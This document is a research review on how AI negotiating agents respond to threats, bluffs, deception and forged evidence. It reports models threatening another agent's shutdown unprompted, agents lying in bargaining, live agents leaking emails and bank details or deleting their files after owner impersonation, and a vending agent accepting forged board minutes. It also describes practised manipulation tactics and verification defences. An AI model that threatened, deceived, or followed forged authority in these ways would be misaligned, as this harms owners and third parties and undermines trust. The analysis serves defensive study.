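These results don't show that Sonnet chose well and the other two badly. If the target's leader were scored on the same scale, giving in and failing to agree would both be worth 0, so the choice would depend on how much harm the threatened review or report would do. The researchers put no value on that harm, so there is no threshold like the packaging company's 0.3 for judging which concessions were mistakes.

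The coercion negotiations were also shorter, because an oversight limited them to eight messages instead of the 12 allowed in the other conditions. Every coercion run that ended without a deal had reached that limit. Some of those targets might have given in later, so the 44.7% no-deal rate is an upper bound. The threatener's instructions also barred it from conceding, suggesting other slots or arguing the merits. For these reasons, Smith and colleagues warn against comparing the coercion outcomes directly with the others.

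The same warning applies to Sonnet's offers. Sonnet offered a mutually acceptable slot in 94% of runs when the other assistant used argument, but in only 27% when it used coercion. Coercion may have made Sonnet less willing to compromise, or those runs may have had too few messages and too little discussion of alternatives for it to reach a compromise.

Deception worked better than coercion, even against Sonnet, which gave up the preferred slot in 53% of deception runs. False statements can't explain all of the effect, because the graders found them in only about two-thirds of the deception runs, and the other runs scored at least as far above baseline. Still, a target that resists open pressure may be much easier to persuade with false claims. This matters for bluffs, which depend on giving the target a false belief about what the threatener can or will do.

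### Threats or stubbornness

The 53.5% figure is not a concession rate for threats, because the threatener stated a threat in only about 43% of the coercion runs, according to a model that graded the transcripts. Human annotators agreed with the model's judgments about threats 82% of the time across the whole study. Runs without a stated threat scored at least as far above baseline as runs with one.

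The individual pairs make the problem clearer. The table shows how much coercion changed the threatener's average score compared with baseline.

| Threatener | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
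| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

Nine pairs showed a clear gain and seven showed a clear loss. The two smallest losses could be due to chance. Gemini and Grok scored nothing against Sonnet in any run.

Four of the nine gains went to the two Claude models, which almost never threatened anyone. Opus stated a threat in 17 coercion runs and Sonnet in four, or about 4% and 1% of their scheduling runs. Like every other threatener, though, they followed the instruction to hold on to the preferred slot. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have given in to an assistant that just refused to give up its slot.

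Grok threatened in at least 40 runs against each of its three targets and lost ground against all of them. This may not mean that threats backfire, because an agent whose target gives in at once has no need to threaten, so threats will be more common in negotiations that are already going badly. GPT-5.4, by contrast, gained 0.41 against Gemma and 0.42 against GPT-5.4 mini in runs where it stated a threat and made no false claims. These gains were close to its gains over all runs, so the threats don't appear to have added much.

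To separate the effect of threats from that of stubbornness, an experimenter would need a condition in which the assistant keeps to its preferred slot, has no tools and makes no threats. The study's argument condition comes closest, but assistants in it moved off that slot in 19 to 38% of runs, depending on the target, compared with 1 to 3% under coercion.

### The same words without the tool

Even a perfect measure of how often targets gave in to these threats would not show whether they can spot a bluff. The threatener's tools always worked, so its ability to carry out a threat never varied. The design attached no penalty to using them, so threats also never differed in how much carrying them out would hurt the threatener. Each negotiation started afresh, and the target knew nothing about how the threatener had treated anyone else. A target that believed every threat could have produced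 the same results as one that carefully checked each.

There is no comparison with a threatener that sends the same words but lacks the tool. If targets gave in equally often to threateners with and without the tool, they would seem to be responding only to the words.

However, taking the tool away would not be enough to make this a fair test. The target's instructions were the same in every condition, and it received a notice only after the threatener had used a tool. Until then, a threat backed by a working tool would have looked identical to an empty one, so a target that treated them alike would not have made a mistake.

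The experimenter would therefore have to give the target something to check, such as a staff directory listing which assistants may file reviews. The directory would list the threatener in only half the runs, and the messages would be identical in all of them. The difference between the two concession rates would measure how well the target distinguishes threateners that can file a review from those that can't. A second version could keep the threatener's capacity fixed and vary its willingness, for example by telling the target that any assistant that files a review must give up its leader's next three meeting requests.

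The notices would also give the target a short record of whether the threatener carries out its threats. Suppose the threatener says it will file a review unless the target moves by the next message. If the target refuses and no notice follows, the target has seen the threatener fail to carry out one threat.

If the notice arrives, the target learns that the threatener can and will file reviews. The review is permanent, so the target's only reason to concede is the risk of another one. An agent that concedes because it has just been harmed, without considering what the threatener is likely to do next, makes a different error from one that believes a bluff.

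In the study's other settings, the target was a reviewer deciding whether to approve a proposal. When the reviewer rejected a proposal after a threat, it mentioned the threat in 80% of cases and said in 77% that the threat had no bearing on the decision. A reviewer can follow a rule of disregarding threats without judging whether they are credible.

### Managers that threaten subordinates

Smith and colleagues told their threateners to apply pressure, while a 2026 benchmark tested whether models would do so without being told to. The model under test needed a small piece of office work from another agent, Atlas, which politely declined every time. The model could then ask again, report that the task had failed, or report it as complete. The researchers rated the pressure in each request on a nine-step scale, with threats to Atlas's standing and existence at the top.

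Models from four companies (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, even though they had no stated authority over it. Two Claude models almost never did. In versions that hid the ladder from the models, the same four made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations when they were called peers and in 166 of 240 when they were called managers. No model made these threats when explicitly instructed not to coerce.

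The benchmark did not measure whether threats work on subordinates, because Atlas's refusal was part of the design. It also did not test whether the managers would have carried out their threats, so its results cannot be used to separate credible threats from bluffs. Some of the managers' statements may have been warnings rather than threats in Schelling's sense, because the scenario already included Atlas being decommissioned if it failed to do the work, and a manager may have merely passed this on.

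The results are still useful to a target, because they suggest how common threats might be. If models readily threaten to have another agent shut down whenever it refuses a request, many threats will come from senders that don't plan to act and perhaps can't. That would strengthen the case for flat refusal by a target that can't tell credible threats from bluffs.

### Pressure on live agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied six agents outside a scripted negotiation, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to chat servers, lasting memory files and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail.

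The results are case reports. A single case can prove that a failure is possible, which is what the researchers were looking for, but it does not show how often the failure happens. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and one attack that eventually worked had already failed for several of them. A single case also reveals little about a model. Two agents, Doug and Mira, both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but when the same researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher's requests followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira decided to refuse them in future.

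The clearest case of an agent giving way involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, said that this had violated his privacy and rejected each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names and details from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server and told other users that it would no longer respond to them. It refused to erase its whole memory, even when another agent argued that it was exaggerating the loss. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

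Alex never threatened to do anything in particular if Ash refused. He expressed disapproval, and at one point offered forgiveness if Ash erased its memory. Ash had done something wrong and owed him a remedy, so the first concession was reasonable. The later ones are harder to defend, because each was followed by a larger demand. Alex was about as likely to keep pressing after a concession as after a refusal, so giving in didn't help. Ash had several rounds of evidence for this but didn't use it. It also didn't ask its owner, who ended the matter with one message.

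Urgency also worked on agents. A researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach, rejected its suggested fixes and said time was running out. Ash then gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, also running on Kimi K2.5, faced a supposed deadline and handed over messages containing its owner's bank details.

Other attempts failed. One agent refused to send an email under a false sender's address, however harmless the researcher made the exercise sound, and Doug and Mira both rejected a message from someone posing as their owner. Jarvis had given away the bank details but refused to change the account number in the stored email, even when the same researcher argued that it had the access it needed and was probably set up that way to make such corrections.

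Jarvis faced the same researcher both times, so neither the model nor the researcher explains why its two decisions differed. The researcher's demand changed. Jarvis seems to have treated passing on emails as ordinary help and altering them as tampering. An agent that decides this way will resist some pressure, but by judging the demand, without working out what would happen if it refused.

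## False evidence of the power to harm

The threateners in Smith and colleagues' scheduling negotiations had working tools. A bluffer without such tools can still try to look capable of harm, for example by showing a forged bank letter or a sample of "stolen" files that it copied from a public website. An agent that sensibly asks whether the threatener could act will then wrongly conclude that it could.

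No published study appears to have given an agent fabricated evidence that a threatener can harm it and measured whether the agent gives in. Smith and colleagues come closest. Their graders treated false statements about the sender's own abilities or access as a separate kind of deception, and found them in about 10% of the deception runs. But the researchers had told those agents to deceive, not to threaten. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), a study of uncooperative agents, one agent claims 25 units of a shared resource every month and threatens to use up everything if anyone objects. It isn't bluffing, because it has been instructed to make the threat believable and carry it out.

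Oesterheld and colleagues told their agents never to give in to bluffs. But in the prompt's example of a threat worth giving in to, a business owner already recognizes that a competitor can follow through. An agent facing a forger has to work out for itself whether the forger can carry out the threat. The other available evidence is indirect and concerns false claims in bargaining, false identities and forged documents.

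### How far a demonstration should move belief

Suppose the packaging company's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier has the money for a smear campaign. The supplier then sends a bank statement that shows a large balance. If 90% of suppliers with the money would send such a statement, and a share f of those without it would send a convincing forgery, the agent's new belief should be

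(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × f).

The belief rises only to 27% if f is 60%, but to 82% if f is 5%. The statement looks the same in both cases, so the agent can't find the right answer from the document alone.

The table keeps the company's 30% threshold for paying and assumes that a supplier with the money would carry out the threat half the time.

| Share of suppliers without the money that send a convincing forgery | Belief that this supplier has the money | Chance of harm after a refusal | Better choice |
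|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | Pay |
| 5% | 82% | 41% | Pay |
| 15% | 60% | 30% | Either |
| 60% | 27% | 14% | Refuse |
| 90% | 20% | 10% | Refuse |

The statement therefore justifies paying only if fewer than 15% of the suppliers without the money would send a convincing forgery. If the agent assumes 5% when the true figure is 60%, but does the rest of the calculation correctly, it pays $30,000 when refusing would have cost $13,636 on average. This mistake costs the company roughly $16,400 each time.

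The forgery rate won't stay fixed, either. If agents start paying everyone who sends a bank statement, more bluffers will send one.

A second document may also help less than it seems to, because a supplier that can forge the statement can probably forge a bank manager's letter too. If it can, the letter adds nothing, but an agent that treats the letter as independent evidence with its own 5% forgery rate raises its belief from 82% to almost 99%.

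An experimenter could tell the agent how common forgeries are and vary only that figure. If the agent paid as often at 60% as at 5%, it would be taking the document at face value. *TERMS Bench*, a benchmark for price negotiation, already has a suitable structure. It specifies the other side's hidden type and payoffs, so researchers can compare an agent's beliefs with the correct ones. In its tests, leading models nearly always reached a deal but differed in how they used cues and how well calibrated their beliefs were.

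### Credulity in bargaining

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured how readily agents trust what the other side tells them. Two copies of the same model haggled over a cheap product such as rice or soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and these limits always allowed a deal. Both sides sent messages and made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. In some games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. Five models each played 320 games.

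When only one side knew both limits, it misled the other side, which was mildly credulous. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. The informed side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true. The other side's average credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them without pushing back.

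Yet the uninformed side came out ahead, the reverse of what game theory predicts. When the seller knew both limits, buyers got 58 to 70% of the available gain, and when the buyer knew both, sellers got 62 to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's false claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's ambitious offers escaped scrutiny because they rested on no claim.

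A test of how agents respond to bluffs has to count concessions, because an agent can sound trusting and still refuse to concede. A researcher who read only the transcripts would have picked the uninformed agents as the likely victims.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as a seller against an untrained buyer, which made it more dangerous. Its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal. The researchers conclude that the trained models did their damage through their offers, while their language stayed bland. Even these losses are therefore weak evidence that the buyer believed a lie.

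How much to trust a bare claim also depends on who makes it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits. These lies were told in conversation, and a model that readily misstates its minimum price might still refuse to forge a bank statement.

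### Liars that can practise

The attacker earned much more from false claims in *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), where an automated search tried many versions of the attacker's instructions against a fixed target and kept those that earned the most.

In one game, two players divided 100 points, and each had to cover a cost of 30. If they agreed, they had 40 points of profit to share. Otherwise, both got nothing. The table shows average profits over 20 games. In the last column, the target's prompt included extra rules drawn from its own worst games.

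| Target | Attacker before practice | Attacker after practice | Target against practised attacker | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

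Every target lost points on average, although it could have scored zero by refusing. The average scores of GPT-5.2 and its attacker add up to 26, instead of the 40 expected if every game had ended in a deal. This implies that GPT-5.2 reached a deal in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 points in each. The attacker's profit alone doesn't show this and makes GPT-5.2 look fairly resistant.

In this and three other games, the attackers mostly relied on negotiating tactics such as urgency, invented constraints and false accounts of the rules. Some messages in an auction game posed as official notices and warned of a penalty for bidding too high. These are the study's closest examples of a fabricated threat, though the supposed penalty would have come from the organizers, not the attacker. The published profits combine all the tactics, so they don't show how well the fake notices worked.

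The targets knew the true rules and could have checked the attackers' claims against them. A threatened agent usually has nothing comparable to check a threat against, so it may be easier to fool.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft team, reports far lower failure rates when the liar could not practise. The team generated about 30,000 implausible bargaining strategies in advance, some citing invented laws or emergencies. Buyers then used them on model sellers that valued each coffee bean at $4. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold for less than $4 in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5.1 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. In 1,000 games between two copies of GPT-5.1 without these strategies, the seller never took a loss.

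The sellers generally resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority. The researchers suspect that stranger claims succeeded because the models had not learned how to respond to them. An agent trained on many ordinary bluffs could likewise be fooled by an unfamiliar kind of false evidence.

A failure rate of 0.5% across thousands of untried strategies also understates the risk from a bluffer that can discard the bluffs that fail and reuse the few that work, as Wang and colleagues' attackers did. The two studies used different games and mostly different models, so practice may not explain the whole gap between their results. Still, a threatener with access to the same model as the target can rehearse in private and show the target only the bluffs that worked.

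### False authority

A forged bank statement is false evidence of the power to harm, because it makes the agent expect harm if it refuses. A forged order from the agent's owner is false evidence of authority, because it makes the agent think it ought to comply even if nothing bad would follow a refusal. Some lies are false evidence of both. For example, someone who poses as an administrator who can shut the agent down claims the right to give orders and the means to punish refusal.

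Shapira and colleagues tested whether the live agent Ash would accept false authority. A researcher whose requests Ash had already refused changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was wrong and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name as proof of identity. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access.

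After the two-week study, a researcher used the same impersonation to tell Ash about an invented emergency in which a named person was trying to harm the owner and others. Ash sent a defamatory warning to its whole mailing list. The story gave Ash a reason to fear harm, but Ash also had orders from its apparent owner, so the case can't show which persuaded it.

Cruder claims of authority failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags and pointed out that such tags confer no authority.

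In late 2025, forged documents worked on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had set up the agent, Claudius, to make a profit, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. According to To Vima, a Greek news outlet that carries the Journal's account, a reporter showed Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the staff. She also produced fake minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free.

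The forged documents swayed the agents by changing who seemed to be in charge. Nobody threatened the agents, and the documents didn't change what would happen if Claudius kept charging for snacks. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of conversations and instructions may have made the model lose track of its goals. Anthropic added that this version had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to customers. A long dispute with someone who keeps making threats could fill an agent's memory in the same way.

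Sometimes an agent believed a claim without a forgery to support it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote that Claudius ran in the company's offices to choose a name for the new chief executive. A staff member claimed that everyone in their part of the organization had voted for one name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. It later announced that a human employee had won the post itself, and the project's overseers had to step in.

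### Checking the evidence

None of these studies tested a defence against fabricated threats, but several tried or proposed related safeguards.

One safeguard is for an agent to calculate its own result from a proposed deal and reject any loss, which requires no judgment about the other side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) suggest automatic profit checks for supply contracts. In their simulated negotiations, baseline models accepted money-losing contracts in 19.2% of cases, compared with at most 0.6% for stronger models. Such a check would also have prevented the losses in Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, where refusing always paid zero. But it can't identify a bluff, because conceding to any threat means taking a loss, and the agent still has to decide whether refusing would lead to a larger one.

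The rules that Wang and colleagues added to the targets' prompts turned every target's average loss into a profit, although the best result was only 9.3 of the 40 points, less than half of an even share. The targets may have learned to recognize false claims, or they may just have refused more often. The main comparison can't distinguish these explanations because every opponent was an attacker, and an agent that refused everyone would also avoid losses. In preliminary tests, most of the targets with the added rules resisted attackers that had practised again, but some needed further rounds of training. Huang and colleagues warn that hand-written rules cover only the manipulations that their writer can imagine.

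#### Independent verification

Checking with an outside source can settle whether evidence is forged, but it takes time and money. Suppose the packaging company's agent believes there is a 27% chance that the supplier has the money. Without a check, it would refuse, at an average cost of $13,636. If it could find out for certain, it would pay the $30,000 only in the 27% of cases where the supplier has the money, at an average cost of $8,182. The check is therefore worth up to about $5,450.

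The value of an investigation peaks at $12,000 when the belief is 60%, because the agent is then indifferent between its two choices. A $10,000 investigation is worthwhile only if the belief is between 50% and 67%. An agent that investigates every threat thoroughly will waste money, and a bluffer could exploit this by sending many threats that take little effort to make.

Verification also fails if the threatener may control the source. Doug and Mira, two agents studied by Shapira and colleagues, were right to reject a message from someone posing as their owner, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's chat account. The sender had alleged that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, so if the story had been true, the impostor would have controlled that account too. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. A company makes the same mistake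 if it checks a suspicious bank letter by calling the phone number printed on it.

A second agent is a poor check if it makes the same errors as the first. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them.

Outside information worked better. Anthropic had Claudius use research tools to check prices and delivery times before it answered a product request, and considers this one of its most effective changes. Claudius then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but its answers were more realistic. The company made several other changes during the same period and gives no separate figure for this one.

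#### Authenticated records

A permanent user ID or a digital signature can show who sent a message. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions along with the owner's name. This could have exposed the impostor in the new private channel, but it would be harder to do for an agent that works across several platforms.

Authentication proves less about a threat than about an order. A signed bank letter can show that the bank wrote it and that the supplier had the money on that date, but not that the supplier would spend the money on a smear campaign.

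Strict authentication can also shut out honest people. When the supposed owner offered photographs and answers to personal questions, Doug and Mira refused to consider them, and Doug objected that the sender was choosing what counted as proof. That is good reasoning against an impostor, but it would leave an owner who had really lost their accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust. Agents would make a similar mistake with threats if they dismissed a capable threatener because its evidence lacked a signature.

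#### Demonstrations that the target chooses

An agent can make faking harder by choosing what the threatener must demonstrate. Suppose a threatener claims to have stolen all of a company's customer files but really has 10% of them. Any sample the threatener selects will look genuine. If the agent instead names three files at random, the threatener has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to produce all three.

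Some capable threateners will fail such a test too, because they don't want to reveal how they got in or don't think the effort is worthwhile. Answering may also expose private information and so do some of the threatened harm. Suppose 30% of capable threateners would pass and only 1% of incapable ones. If an agent starts with a 20% belief that the threatener is capable, a pass raises it to 88%, but a failure lowers it only to 15%. An agent that took every failure as proof of a bluff would sometimes refuse a threatener that really had the files.
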